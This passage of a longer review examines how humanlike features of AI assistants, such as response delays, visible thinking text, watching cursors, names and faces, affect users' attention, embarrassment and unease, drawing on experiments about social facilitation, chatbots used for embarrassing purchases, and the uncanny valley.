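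The delay did change how thoughtful people found the answers. Their average rating was 5.76 out of 7 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds, although the same model wrote all the answers. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 thought the AI was deliberating or processing. A designer could therefore make an assistant seem more thoughtful by slowing it down, which would waste users' time and mislead them about the quality of the answers.

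The "thinking" text that some chatbots display can also give users more to read without telling them how the work is going. Some of it sets out steps towards an answer, which a user can check, but some only describes the chatbot's attitude, such as an aim to be supportive. *Watching AI Think* (2026) compared chatbots that showed emotionally supportive thoughts, thoughts about expertise, or no thoughts. People described the chatbot with no visible thoughts as less warm and thought it was making little effort. Both findings are about people's impressions of the chatbot, not whether they could follow its work.

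Waits of a minute or more are a different problem, and they have become common as assistants take on larger jobs. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used AI agents every day. Ten often watched the agent work in case it made a mistake, but many found its running commentary hard to follow. "I don't know what it's doing," one said. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and seven turned to their phones or social media, sometimes for longer than they had intended.

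The researchers then built Sidecar, a second chat beside the agent's. It listed decisions the agent had made without asking the user and suggested ideas to explore. Users could also ask it questions without interrupting the agent. Sixteen people made short videos or simple web tools, once with Sidecar and once without. A typical wait for the agent lasted a little over a minute.

| Result | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
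|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Attention felt fragmented (median, 1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Felt they made progress during the wait (median, 1 to 7) | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand (median, 1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Sidecar reduced distraction but doubled mental demand. Participants welcomed some of the added thinking because it was about their own project and showed them gaps in their instructions. They were less happy to work out how a suggestion related to what the agent was doing, especially when the suggestion looked several steps ahead. Low mental load is therefore not always the right goal, since a user who stops thinking about the job may feel little load and miss a mistake.

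Without Sidecar, people had to keep checking whether the agent had finished or needed them. One said, "your vigilance is everywhere". A short notice when the agent finishes or needs an answer would remove much of this checking without adding a stream of text to read. *Sidekick* (2026) tested richer feedback of this kind, from an agent that operated a computer and made deliberate mistakes while people did another task. Participants found that the feedback helped them step in on time and pick up where they had left off, and it did not increase their mental load.

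## Feeling watched and judged

An assistant can also distract a user without doing anything, if the user starts to wonder what it thinks of them. Suppose the cursor of an assistant called Maya rests beside a clumsy sentence. Maya hasn't commented, but the writer deletes the sentence before finishing it. Later, the writer searches the web for when to use a semicolon, because the question seems too basic to ask Maya.

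Humanlike cues suggest that the assistant has a mind and could therefore form an opinion of the person using it. People who expect to be judged become guarded, which makes using the assistant a social burden. None of these steps is certain, since a person can notice a name and a cursor without sensing a mind, or sense a mind and not care about its opinion.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people perform differently in front of a character on a screen. In other experiments, people often preferred dealing with a machine rather than a person for embarrassing errands, but this preference was weaker when the machine looked human.

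### Why an audience helps or hinders

Psychologists often use the term social facilitation only for the way an audience improves performance on easy or well-practiced tasks, and call the worse performance on hard or unfamiliar ones social inhibition.

In 1965, the psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed that the presence of other people raises arousal, and that an aroused person is more likely to respond in the way they have practiced most. That response is usually right on an easy task but often wrong on a hard one, so arousal can help or hurt performance. A fast typist with an audience might type "their" even faster than usual, but also type it by mistake when the text contains the surname "Thier".

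Zajonc thought the mere presence of others was enough to affect performance, but Nickolas Cottrell thought people also had to expect to be judged. Rickenberg and Reeves (2000), in *The Effects of Animated Characters on Anxiety, Task Performance, and Evaluations*, describe how Cottrell tested this in 1968. People worked alone, in front of two attentive spectators, or near two people wearing blindfolds. They performed worse in front of the spectators, but the blindfolded pair had no effect. Psychologists call worry about an observer's judgment "evaluation apprehension."

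A third explanation is that an observer competes with the task for people's limited attention, and this conflict changes how they perform.

If Zajonc is right, an assistant character that merely blinks in the corner of the screen could affect the user's work. If Cottrell is right, it should do so mainly when it appears to follow what the user is doing. If the cause is divided attention, a flashing advertisement might do as much harm as a face.

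### A character that takes notes

Rickenberg and Reeves tested these ideas with a cartoon character less than two inches tall. Eighty-four Stanford students did difficult tasks, such as comparing mutual funds or configuring a computer, on imitations of two commercial websites. One group had no character on screen. Another had a character that read a book, stretched and rubbed its eyes, but never looked at the student. For the third group, the same character watched the student and the web page, photographed the page and made notes when the student submitted information.

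Students with the watching character were more anxious than the others and completed fewer tasks correctly. The idle character had a much weaker effect. Anxiety was slightly higher with it than with no character, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.08).

This pattern fits Cottrell's explanation best, because the character did the most harm when it seemed to be assessing the work. But the watching character also reacted to the student's actions, which may have made it more distracting. A character that juggled whenever the student clicked would have been a useful comparison.

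Students who believed that success depends on luck and other people, rather than on their own actions, were the most anxious when watched. The researchers had given 159 people a questionnaire about this belief and chose the 42 highest and 42 lowest scorers for the experiment. Because they left out everyone in the middle, the difference would probably be smaller among ordinary users.

The character did not significantly affect how much students liked the websites or how easy they found them to use. Students with the watching character also trusted the websites' content more. A company that relied on a satisfaction survey could therefore have kept the character without noticing that it made people anxious and less accurate.

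The paper reports the same value, 4.6, for four different comparisons, which suggests misprints. The overall tests for anxiety and accuracy were both significant, but the result for trust is less secure. The paper reports a significant difference in trust between the watching character and no character, but the value it gives (1.2) is too small to be significant.

### Knowing that nobody is there

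Anyone using an assistant today knows, or can easily find out, that no person is controlling its cursor. In 2003, Hoyt, Blascovich and Swinth tested whether such knowledge removes the effect of an observer by changing what people believed about the same two virtual observers. *Can Virtual Observers Affect Our Behavior?* (Sterna, Strojny and Rębilas, 2019) describes the experiment.

Participants wore virtual reality headsets and practiced one of two tasks that involved recognizing or categorizing things. They then either continued with that task, which practice had made easy, or switched to the other, which was harder because it was new. Some worked alone, while others worked in front of a virtual man and woman who blinked and moved their heads slightly. The experimenter told some of the participants in this second group that a computer controlled the figures. For the rest, two assistants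 came into the room, put on headsets and said they would join the participant in the virtual world.

Participants did worse on the new task only when they believed that people controlled the figures. Those who thought a computer controlled the figures did about as well as those who worked alone. No group did significantly better on the practiced task with an audience.

This result suggests that an openly artificial assistant should do little harm. But one group had also just met two real people, so the groups differed in more than their beliefs. Participants in that group may have felt watched by those two people, whatever the figures on the screen looked like.

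Several experiments have found that people do worse on hard tasks in front of a virtual character, even when they don't believe a human is watching. Zanbaka and colleagues had 85 students judge whether equations were correct, alone or in front of an observer. Students did worse on hard equations in front of a virtual woman who yawned, coughed and looked around, even though the researchers had told them that a computer controlled her. A real person had the same effect. In Park and Catrambone's experiment, a virtual head slowed students down on hard puzzles, though they had been told it was an artificial intelligence. In a typing experiment by Hall and Henningsen, an animated icon much like Clippy hindered people when they typed made-up words.

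Realism may matter too. Durnez, Bombeke and colleagues, in *Fake people, real effects*, had 59 people tap eight spheres in virtual reality in the order they lit up. In half the rounds, the order followed a learnable pattern. Some participants worked in an empty virtual room, some in front of four computer-generated people, and some in front of a looped film of four real people looking into the camera. All participants knew that nobody in the room was live.

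People in the empty room were 13% faster in the last set of predictable rounds than in the first, and people with the computer-generated audience were 12% faster. People with the filmed audience did not get significantly faster and made more mistakes, completing 88% of the sequences correctly compared with 93% in the empty room.

| Experiment | Observer | What participants believed | Performance on the hard or new task |
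|---|---|---|---|
| Hoyt and colleagues | Virtual man and woman | People controlled them | Worse |
| Hoyt and colleagues | Virtual man and woman | A computer controlled them | No clear effect |
| Zanbaka and colleagues | Virtual woman | A computer controlled her | Worse |
| Park and Catrambone | Virtual head | It was an AI | Slower |
| Durnez and colleagues | Four computer-generated people | They were not live | No clear effect |
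| Durnez and colleagues | Film of four people | They were not live | Slower learning, more mistakes |

On this evidence, believing that a human is watching can affect people, but they can also react to an observer they know is artificial. Appearance alone doesn't explain the results, because Durnez and colleagues' computer-generated people had no clear effect while Park and Catrambone's single head did. The filmed audience's effect needs a larger test, because Durnez and colleagues had only about 20 people in each group.

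### How large the effect is

Listing only the striking experiments can mislead, because others found no effect. Sterna and colleagues reviewed 13 experiments that compared people working alone with people in the presence of virtual characters. Three found only that the characters improved performance, four found only that they worsened it, five found neither effect, and one, by Park and Catrambone, found both.

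On average, an observer improved performance on easy tasks by 0.18 of a standard deviation and worsened it on hard tasks by the same amount. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals from a loss of 0.28 to a gain of 0.64 for easy tasks and from a loss of 0.40 to a gain of 0.04 for hard tasks. An average loss of 0.18 would mean that an observed person did worse than an unobserved one about 55% of the time.

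According to Durnez and colleagues, Baldwin and colleagues ran three experiments in 2015 specifically to replicate the effect and found no evidence for it. In 2010, Hayes and colleagues saw differences in the expected directions on simple and complex arithmetic, but none was statistically significant.

Design flaws in some of the experiments may have hidden a real effect. Sterna and colleagues point out that researchers sometimes stayed in the room with participants who were supposed to be working alone, so everyone had an audience. Durnez and colleagues add that participants often practiced the easy task until they had almost no room to improve.

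The effects in other experiments may have had little to do with being observed. In one, a robot in the cockpit of a spaceship commented aloud on the player's mistakes, which could have been distracting. In another, women on a rowing machine went further alongside a virtual rower who they believed was a real teammate, but they may have been trying to keep up.

An artificial observer probably makes a small difference on average. The effect is probably larger when the user finds the task hard and the observer seems to be following it closely. An AI cursor can create that impression without a face, as it did for some writers in Yin and colleagues' experiment. But unlike a language model, none of the virtual observers described here could understand the work they were watching.

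### Looking foolish when asking for help

Feeling watched may also discourage people from asking an assistant for help, which is its main purpose. Asking reveals what a person doesn't know, and that can be embarrassing even when the helper is a program.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Will I Look Dumb?* describes an online experiment with 187 people. They saw three words, such as "room", "blood" and "salts", and had to find a fourth that went with all of them, in this case "bath". The researchers presented the task as a measure of intelligence. On the harder problems, a computer icon automatically gave a hint. For some participants the icon had a face and a speech bubble, and for others it looked like an ordinary computer.

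People felt more embarrassed about getting help from the icon with a face, but only if they believed that intelligence is fixed. They may have seen needing a hint as a sign of a permanent limit rather than of an ability they could improve with practice.

The hints arrived automatically, so the ratings measure how help felt and can't show on their own whether a face would stop people from asking for it. Still, the result is a warning for tutoring assistants, because the students most worried about their ability may be the ones who most need to ask basic questions.

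### Embarrassing errands

Shopping is a convenient way to study the fear of judgment, because the same purchase can involve a person, a humanlike machine or a plain machine. *Robots do not judge* (Holthöwer and van Doorn, 2022) reports five studies, the first four of which compared robots with people in more and less embarrassing situations.

In the first study, students collected a free sample and had to tell the person or robot in charge which product they needed. Some collected an item they found embarrassing, such as hemorrhoid cream, and others collected a less embarrassing one, such as hand cream. In the second, Facebook advertisements for a health adviser mentioned either obesity or fitness. In the third, people imagined a restaurant host turning them away, either because they had forgotten to book or because the restaurant was full. In the fourth, people imagined collecting antibiotics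 for either a sexually transmitted disease or an ear infection.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Embarrassing situation | Less embarrassing situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free sample (98 students) | Share who chose the robot over the person | 75% | 32% |
| Advertisement (11,815 users) | Share who clicked | Robot 1.26%, human 0.74% | Robot 0.93%, human 0.73% |
| Restaurant (380 people) | Willingness to try the owners' other restaurant (1 to 7) | Robot 3.77, human 3.50 | Robot 3.75, human 3.89 |
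| Pharmacy (407 people) | Intention to get the medicine there (1 to 7) | Robot 5.48, human 5.15 | Robot 5.24, human 5.94 |

The free sample study is the most convincing, because students made a real choice and met a real robot or person. The novelty of a robot can't easily explain the result, since it would also have attracted the students collecting hand cream. The advertisement also tested real behavior, but the numbers are small. If each version reached about the same number of users, the obesity advertisement got only about 15 more clicks with the robot than with the human adviser.

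In the restaurant and pharmacy studies, people rated the human as less appealing when the situation was embarrassing, while their ratings of the robot hardly changed. The pharmacy study also measured how judged people expected to feel. For the sexually transmitted disease, the average was 4.10 out of 7 with a human pharmacist and 2.77 with a robot. For the ear infection, it was about 2 with either.

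Jin, Walker and Reczek found a similar preference with chatbots. Their seven experiments had more than 6,000 participants, according to Roddel's *Consumers prefer dealing with chatbots over humans when buying ‘embarrassing’ products online* (2025). Their early account, *Conversations with Machines* (2021), gives figures for several of the experiments. The human and chatbot versions differed only in the agent's icon and name, such as "Sam" or "Chatbot".

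In one experiment, 304 students talked to a working chatbot that they believed came from a dating service. It asked ten questions, some about sex, which the students could skip. They answered an average of 9.29 questions when the agent appeared to be a chatbot and 8.42 when it appeared to be a person. In another experiment, 595 people were asked nine questions about their skin and answered an average of 7.90 for the apparent chatbot and 7.15 for the apparent person.

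People in the skin care experiment were also more likely to give their email address to the chatbot than to the human agent. Judging by the published test result, about 18% of the chatbot group and 11% of the human agent group did so. *Conversations with Machines* lists 62.3% for the chatbot and 37.7% for the human agent, but these figures add up to exactly 100%, so they are probably shares of everyone who gave an address.

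Two accounts of another experiment give different figures. Students imagined choosing between an online drugstore with a human agent and one with a chatbot. In the 2021 account, 57% chose the chatbot when buying diarrhea medicine and 26% when buying hay fever medicine. Jin's later summary, *Why shoppers prefer chatbots for embarrassing purchases* (Fast Company, 2025), gives over 80% for diarrhea medicine and 9% for hay fever medicine. In both accounts, more students chose the chatbot for diarrhea medicine, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

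### When the machine looks human

These comparisons show that a machine can spare people the embarrassment of facing a person, but not that a humanlike machine is worse than a plain one. In Jin, Walker and Reczek's most important experiment on that question, 1,501 people imagined buying diarrhea medicine online. The store offered help from a human agent, a chatbot with a human name and profile photo, or a chatbot with a machinelike name and icon.

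People were most willing to engage with the plain chatbot and least willing to engage with the human agent. Dolan (2024), in *Why would shoppers prefer chatbots to humans?*, reports that the chatbot's advantage shrank when it had humanlike features. The 2021 account gives averages for what seems to be an earlier version of this experiment, with 1,316 people. On a seven-point scale, the plain chatbot was 0.72 points ahead of the human agent, while the chatbot with a name and a photo was 0.31 ahead, less than half as much.

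Holthöwer and van Doorn's fifth study used the pharmacy scenario again, this time comparing Jia Jia, a lifelike robot that resembles a young woman, with a robot that had no human features. Among people collecting medicine for a sexually transmitted disease, those who saw Jia Jia felt more judged and were less inclined to get the medicine there. For an ear infection, the robot's appearance made no significant difference to how judged people felt or how inclined they were to get the medicine there.

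The researchers also ran a three-way comparison like Jin, Walker and Reczek's. The table shows the averages for embarrassing products. The figures for feeling judged come from two separate studies with the same scenario and questions, so comparisons between the human and the robots are only approximate.

| Result (1 to 7) | Human | Humanlike machine | Plain machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin, Walker and Reczek: willingness to engage | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.67 |
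| Holthöwer and van Doorn: intention to get the product | 5.75 | 5.58 | 6.03 |
| Holthöwer and van Doorn: feeling judged | 4.10 | 2.87 | 2.34 |

Even a very lifelike robot made people feel much less judged than a human pharmacist did, but they were no more inclined to get the product from the robot. Something other than judgment probably made them reluctant, such as unease at a robot that looks almost human.

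The researchers' own analysis supports this. They estimated how much of Jia Jia's disadvantage arose because the robot's appearance increased social presence, which made people feel judged and so put them off. This effect accounted for 0.09 points of the total 0.41-point difference. The fear of judgment seems to be a real drawback of humanlike design, but it may be minor compared with the other effects of the machine's appearance.

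### A chatbot compared with a search bar

A shopper with an embarrassing question can often avoid conversation by using a search bar. In *The Effect of Anticipated Embarrassment on the Preference for Using Chatbots*, Sengupta, Chatterjee and Parker (2021) compared an ordinary search bar with a chatbot named Emma. They asked 398 people to imagine looking for information about preventing sexually transmitted diseases and about assembling furniture.

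For the furniture, people were about equally likely to use Emma and the search bar (6.64 and 6.99 on a nine-point scale). For the diseases, they were less likely to use Emma (5.21 compared with 6.32). The speed and familiarity of search bars probably don't explain this difference, because they should matter for furniture too.

In a smaller experiment, 89 people imagined looking for advice about flatulence. Among those with low self-esteem, the more embarrassed they expected to feel, the less likely they were to ask Emma. Among those with high self-esteem, embarrassment made no difference.

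These results are compatible with the preference for chatbots over people because the experiments compared chatbots with different alternatives. Together, they suggest that people with something to hide prefer a search bar to a named chatbot, and a chatbot to a person. A designer may therefore reduce embarrassment by replacing a human agent with Maya, but increase it by replacing a search box with Maya.

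However, people who were offered Emma did not expect the search about diseases to be more embarrassing than people who were offered the search bar did. Their average rating was slightly lower, at 4.62 compared with 5.18. The question was about searching for the information in general, so people who had already decided not to ask Emma may have imagined browsing the site alone. But if Emma's humanlike features put people off by embarrassing them, the ratings should ideally have been higher among those who were offered Emma.

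### Doubt about who is there

Humanlike cues can also make people unsure whether they are talking to a machine. Jin, Walker and Reczek gave 795 women an agent that could have been a person or a machine. Dolan reports that more of them took it for a person when they imagined buying a personal lubricant than when they imagined buying body lotion. When the stakes are higher, people seem to prepare for the more embarrassing possibility, which is that the agent is human.

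Labeling an agent as a chatbot may not fully stop people from sensing a mind in it. In another of these experiments, participants knew that a humanlike agent was a chatbot, but those who worried more about how they came across on sexual topics still credited it with more capacity to feel than less worried participants did. Their worry may have led them to sense a mind, or people who readily sense minds may also worry more about being judged.

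Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt (2021), in *That's so Embarrassing!*, tested whether a company should tell customers that an agent is a chatbot. In a neutral situation, people were more willing to use an agent that did not reveal this, because it created more social presence. In an embarrassing situation, they were less willing to use an agent that hid it.

Stores have a practical reason, as well as an ethical one, to be honest about whether an agent is a machine. Leaving this unclear may make the agent seem somewhat warmer to a customer buying a lamp, but for an embarrassing purchase such as hemorrhoid cream, it gives up the main advantage of a machine, which is that customers feel less judged.

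### When people want a listener

Humanlike design does not make everyone more guarded. *Why do consumers with social phobia prefer anthropomorphic customer service chatbots?* (Jin and Youn, 2021) found that people with high social phobia preferred more humanlike chatbots to less humanlike ones. This is surprising if a human appearance mainly makes people feel judged, because these people should fear judgment most. Perhaps humanlike chatbots offer them some company when being with people is difficult.

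Qin and colleagues' review also gives no sign that sociable chatbots make people withhold information, since its measure of use, which included disclosure, showed no drop. People also do not always open up more to a machine than to a person. Kleinert and colleagues' participants wrote less when they believed their partner was an AI.

The explanation may be what the user wants from the exchange. Someone buying diarrhea medicine wants as little attention as possible, so a sense of company is a drawback, while someone talking about a treasured memory wants another person to care about it. The University of Kansas' *Study finds people prefer AI chatbots when discussing embarrassing health info* describes a similar split in a study of 100 people, who preferred a chatbot when embarrassed but a human when angry. An angry person may want a listener who can form an opinion and take their side.

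These differences make it risky to use an assistant's humanlikeness to predict how much a person will reveal to it. For instance, some users of a mental health chatbot feel ashamed and others feel alone, and the two groups may want opposite things from it.

### The machine's opinion and the record

Users can become guarded because they fear the assistant itself will think badly of them, like a writer who hides a clumsy draft from it. They can also fear that other people will read what they wrote, such as an employer, a family member or someone at the company that runs the assistant. An employee who won't ask a company chatbot about sick leave probably has this fear.

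People can feel the second fear without any humanlike cues. Rickenberg and Reeves describe research by Aiello and Svec, who found that people did worse on a complex task when a computer monitored their work for someone else. The monitoring hurt performance as much as an observer in the room did, although the screen showed no face or character. Later research by Stanton and Barnes-Farrell found that people could avoid this drop in performance if they felt able to prevent or delay the monitoring, even if they never did.

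Removing a name or a cursor may make users feel less watched by the assistant, but it does nothing about their fear that other people will read their conversations. To address that fear, designers would need to tell users who can read their conversations, store as little as possible and let users turn recording off. Hiding all signs of activity could make matters worse if users later discovered that the assistant had been reading their drafts.

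People may also worry too little about the record a chatbot keeps, because a plain design can make them feel safe from judgment without making their information any safer. Those who gave their email address to the skin care chatbot avoided an awkward moment with a person, but they also told the company who they were. Sengupta and colleagues cite research by Ng and colleagues in which people were more willing to give account numbers and payment details to a machinelike financial chatbot than to a humanlike one.

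These shopping experiments don't show how the two fears combine. To find out, researchers could give people a plain or a humanlike assistant and tell half of each group that a person might read the transcript. If people held back with the humanlike assistant even when nobody else could read the transcript, they would be reacting to what it seemed to think of them.

### Whether language models change the answer

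Most of the shopping research predates ChatGPT, and many participants only imagined a conversation. Its main explanation is that people don't think a chatbot has a mind that could judge them. This may be less true of a chatbot that replies fluently to anything. Most people in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' research rated a standard chatbot towards the "conscious" end of a scale, though they rarely mentioned consciousness in their own words.

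If people sense a mind in fluent conversation, a machinelike name and icon may offer less protection against feeling judged than they did in 2021. But in Raveendhran and Foulk's experiments, people who received live support from a chatbot feared judgment less than those who received it from a person, which suggests that much of the protection remains.

Users also have more reason to expect current assistants to judge their work. The cartoon character in Rickenberg and Reeves's experiment only pretended to take notes, while a language model can point out a weak argument or an obvious mistake in code, and users often ask it to. A writer might welcome criticism they asked for and still not want to feel that Maya is judging every unfinished sentence.

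Feeling watched may help people practice for tasks they will perform in front of others. Someone rehearsing a job interview, for example, may get more from an assistant that makes them slightly nervous. Durnez and colleagues suggest that training in front of virtual onlookers could slow people's learning but better prepare them to perform in front of real people, as a surgeon does when operating in front of colleagues. Their experiment did not test this, because no participant repeated the task in front of a different audience.

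## Unease and broken expectations

Humanlike cues can put people off even when they don't feel judged. Suppose an assistant named Maya greets a writer with "I barely slept either." The writer knows that software doesn't sleep and finds the remark creepy. Later, the writer asks Maya to move a table to the next page, and Maya deletes it instead. The same mistake from a plain assistant would be irritating, but it is more disappointing from one that talks like an experienced colleague.

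People can find an assistant creepy before anything has gone wrong, but they are disappointed only after it fails, so a designer could fix one problem without fixing the other. Most research on creepiness concerns robots and animated faces, and its findings may not apply to an assistant that communicates only by text or voice.

### Mori's curve

In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to machines as the machines become more humanlike, but only up to a point. *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), the authorized English translation of his 1970 essay, plots affinity, roughly a feeling of warmth or kinship, against human likeness.

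Mori's graph plots people's affinity for a thing against how closely it resembles a person. An industrial robot is near the bottom left corner because it hardly resembles a person and people feel little for it. A toy robot with a face, arms and legs is halfway up the first hill. Beyond the top of that hill, affinity falls steeply and becomes negative, forming the "uncanny valley". Mori puts a realistic prosthetic hand near the bottom of the valley. It passes for a real hand at a glance, but a handshake feels eerie because the grip is cold and limp. The curve then rises to a second, higher peak, where Mori places healthy people.

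Mori thought movement would make the peaks of the uncanny valley graph higher and the valley deeper. One robot built for the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face to let it smile. According to its designer, the smile turned creepy at half speed. If small timing errors can make a face creepy, they might also spoil a voice, for example when it laughs a moment too late.

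Mori offered the curve as advice, not as a summary of data. Designers who chase the second peak risk falling into the valley, so Mori recommended aiming for the first. Eyeglasses, for example, look good without imitating eyes. *No Place for Robots* objects that later writers have given the idea an almost "natural-law"-like status. <br>

### Whether the valley exists

The evidence justifies some of the caution that *No Place for Robots* urges. People react badly to some almost-human things, but exactly how their reactions change with human likeness is much less certain.

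*A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) pooled 72 studies, most of which showed people pictures or videos of faces, robots and animated characters. People reacted worse to the almost-human ones by an average of 1.01 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.22), a large effect.

That average mixes two kinds of comparison. Almost-human characters did worse than real people by 1.34 standard deviations, but this is weak evidence for a valley, because people may prefer people to machines. Comparing them with more obviously artificial characters is a better test, and almost-human characters did worse there too, by 0.64 standard deviations.

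Even these figures are probably too high. Smaller studies reported larger effects, and when Diel and colleagues dropped the least precise 27% of the results, the overall average fell to 0.68. They also had to leave out 26 eligible studies that reported too little detail, mostly where those studies had found no significant effect. However, a check of the published p-values suggested that the effect is real and not just a product of selective reporting.

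It is also unclear whether people feel uneasy because something looks almost human. Distorting faces produced the largest effect of any technique (1.46), and the effect was even larger in four studies of animals (1.94). People find a cat with misplaced eyes unsettling even though it doesn't look almost human.

In *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022) pooled 49 studies in which 3,556 people rated real robots, in person or in photos and videos, and found no drop in likeability. Liking rose with human likeness until about three-quarters of the way along the scale, then levelled off. But hardly any robots scored above 3.5 out of 5 for human likeness, so there is little data beyond roughly the point where the valley should begin. Movement made robots seem more humanlike but no more or less likeable, and it did not change the shape of the curve, although few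 of the robots were motionless.

The two reviews are compatible. Many studies in the first used images made to look odd, while the second covered mostly friendly, plainly mechanical robots such as the toy-like NAO. Designers can therefore make a robot somewhat more humanlike before this causes problems, if it ever does.

Newer studies have found other patterns in how people respond to humanlike robots. Ratajczyk analyzed more than 220,000 YouTube comments and found that sentiment became more negative as robots became more humanlike overall, while facial features had a more complicated relationship with eeriness. In *Electrophysiological Correlates of the Uncanny Valley*, Yamaguchi, Bautista and Daly (2026) found that a brain response called the N400 both rose and fell as robot faces became more humanlike. The N400 usually reflects how hard something is to make sense of, so it is not a direct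 measure of unease.

Some of the disagreement comes from the questions researchers ask. Diel and colleagues found that ratings of likeability and warmth are poor at detecting the uncanny valley, and recommend asking whether something is eerie or creepy. They point out that a viewer might feel warmly towards the conductor in the film *The Polar Express* and still find the animation uncanny. Similarly, a company that asks users only whether they like its assistant could fail to learn that some find it eerie.

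People also differ in how they respond to humanlike design. Ratajczyk found that beliefs about human uniqueness influenced how eerie people found artificial characters. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which autistic people preferred robots and chatbots that were not humanlike, though that preference may not come from unease.

### Mismatched features

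One explanation for the uncanny valley is that people notice when some features look human and others don't, as with lifelike skin and glassy eyes. A related idea, configural processing, is that people recognize a face from how its parts fit together, so even small errors in a familiar arrangement stand out.

Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, compared nine groups of theories. They had 136 people rate ten kinds of images for eeriness and coldness, then checked which theories had predicted the results. Configural processing predicted eight of the nine significant effects, and simple mismatch predicted six. These counts are not fully comparable, because some theories make more predictions than others and so have more chances to be right.

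The meta-analysis also gives little support to the idea that simple mismatch causes unease. Experiments that swapped features between different kinds of faces, or paired a character with the wrong kind of voice, had no significant effect on average. But realism does seem to make people less forgiving of distortions. Diel and colleagues describe an experiment in which exaggerated expressions looked stranger on more realistic faces.

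### Machines that seem to feel

*Feeling robots and human zombies* (Gray and Wegner, 2012) argues that a humanlike face is unnerving because it suggests that a machine can feel. The paper distinguishes experience, the capacity to feel and sense, from agency, the capacity to plan and act. People expect machines to do things, but not to feel hungry or afraid.

In the first of three experiments, people watched a 12-second video of a robot, filmed either from behind, showing its wiring, or from the front, showing its humanlike face. In the other two, people read descriptions that gave a computer or a man different mental abilities.

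| Participants | What they saw or read about | Average unease (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | Robot from behind | 1.32 |
| 120 | Robot from the front | 1.77 |
| 45 | Powerful but otherwise normal computer | 1.22 |
| 45 | Computer that could plan and control itself | 1.36 |
| 45 | Computer that could feel hunger and fear | 3.27 |
| 44 | Normal man | 1.88 |
| 44 | Man who could not plan or set goals | 1.98 |
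| 44 | Man who could not feel pain, pleasure or fear | 2.88 |

The computer experiment is the most relevant to assistants because the computer had no face or body. Gray and Wegner suggest that a sophisticated chatbot that conveys emotions could be unnerving for the same reason. But they told participants outright that the computer had feelings. A chatbot that writes "I'm so sorry to hear that" isn't stating that it has feelings, and most users probably take the phrase as politeness.

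In *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind* (Stein and Ohler, 2017), 92 participants used virtual reality to watch a man and a woman chat in a plaza. According to ZME Science, the characters complained about the heat, and the man sympathized when the woman grumbled about a late friend. Everyone saw the same exchange, but the researchers varied what participants believed about whether humans or computers controlled the characters and whether the dialogue was scripted or spontaneous. People found the scene eeriest when they thought that computers controlled the characters and that the dialogue was spontaneous.

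Since the characters looked the same in every version, appearance can't explain the difference. The study still differed from ordinary use, because participants watched two machines sympathize with each other rather than receiving sympathy themselves.

Responses to today's chatbots are hard to explain if sensing a mind in a machine is enough to unsettle people. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' ten-country experiment, most people rated a standard chatbot towards the "conscious" end of a scale, yet most also wanted a more humanlike one. Perhaps people now expect chatbots to sound as if they have feelings, so they no longer find it unsettling.

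### A threat to being human

Very humanlike machines may also make people feel less special. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016), in *Blurring human–machine distinctions*, showed people pictures of mechanical robots, humanoid robots with human-shaped bodies, and androids, which look almost exactly like people. Participants judged androids the most likely to harm humans and human identity. The second of the paper's two studies linked this judgment to a belief that androids blur the line between people and machines.

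In the first study, the robots' appearance, not the mind people attributed to them, accounted for the perceived harm. This conflicts with Gray and Wegner's account, though the two teams measured different reactions. Someone can worry about what androids will do to society without feeling uneasy when they see a picture of one.

Language models may threaten human distinctiveness even when they don't look human. Stein and MacDorman (2024) argue in *After confronting one uncanny valley, another awaits* that advances in AI have exposed an "uncanny valley of mind", as machines simulate intelligence, empathy and creativity. A novelist might be more disturbed by a good short story from an unnamed text box than by a weak one from a named assistant like Maya. If so, the unease comes from what the assistant can do, and removing its name would not reduce it much.

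### Unpredictability and intrusion

Creepiness can also come from not knowing what something will do or how much it knows. Diel and colleagues describe a proposal by Langer and König that eeriness is a fearful response to humanlike things, whereas creepiness is anxiety about new or unpredictable people and situations. Nobody had tested this distinction properly when they wrote.

There is better evidence that intrusion matters. In two experiments with 871 people in total, participants read descriptions of robots and found those that could detect thoughts eerier than those that could detect emotions, perhaps because people are used to others being able to sense their emotions but not their thoughts. The participants only imagined the robots, but the result fits the complaint of the writer who found Yin and colleagues' AI cursor eerie because it seemed to be reading what the writer had written.

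The four explanations predict that different versions of Maya would cause the most unease:

| Explanation | Most unsettling version of Maya |
|---|---|
| Mismatched features | A lifelike voice with flat or badly timed emotion |
| Machines that seem to feel | A plain text box that says it is lonely |
| A threat to being human | Any version that seems as creative or caring as a person |
| Unpredictability and intrusion | A version that reads private drafts, or guesses the writer's plans, without being asked |

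Only unease about a mismatch depends on how well Maya, an AI assistant, imitates a person. A more natural voice should fix the mismatch, but it could make Maya's claim of loneliness more disturbing. It would not help a writer who dislikes Maya reading their drafts.

### Text and voice assistants

*In the shades of the uncanny valley* (Ciechanowski, Przegalinska and colleagues, 2019) compared a text chatbot with one that displayed its answers and also had an animated avatar read them aloud. The researchers measured participants' facial muscle activity, breathing, heart activity and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. They also asked how the conversation had felt.

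People who used the text chatbot reported less uncanniness and fewer negative feelings than people who used the animated avatar, and their bodies reacted less strongly. The bodily measures are useful because people can't easily adjust them to be polite. But a strong reaction could reflect interest or surprise as well as unease, and a talking face gives people more to react to. The avatar also added a face, movement and a voice together, so the experiment can't show which one caused the discomfort. Because it compared only two versions, it can't show an uncanny valley either. It supports the simpler conclusion that a crude animated face can make a chatbot worse.

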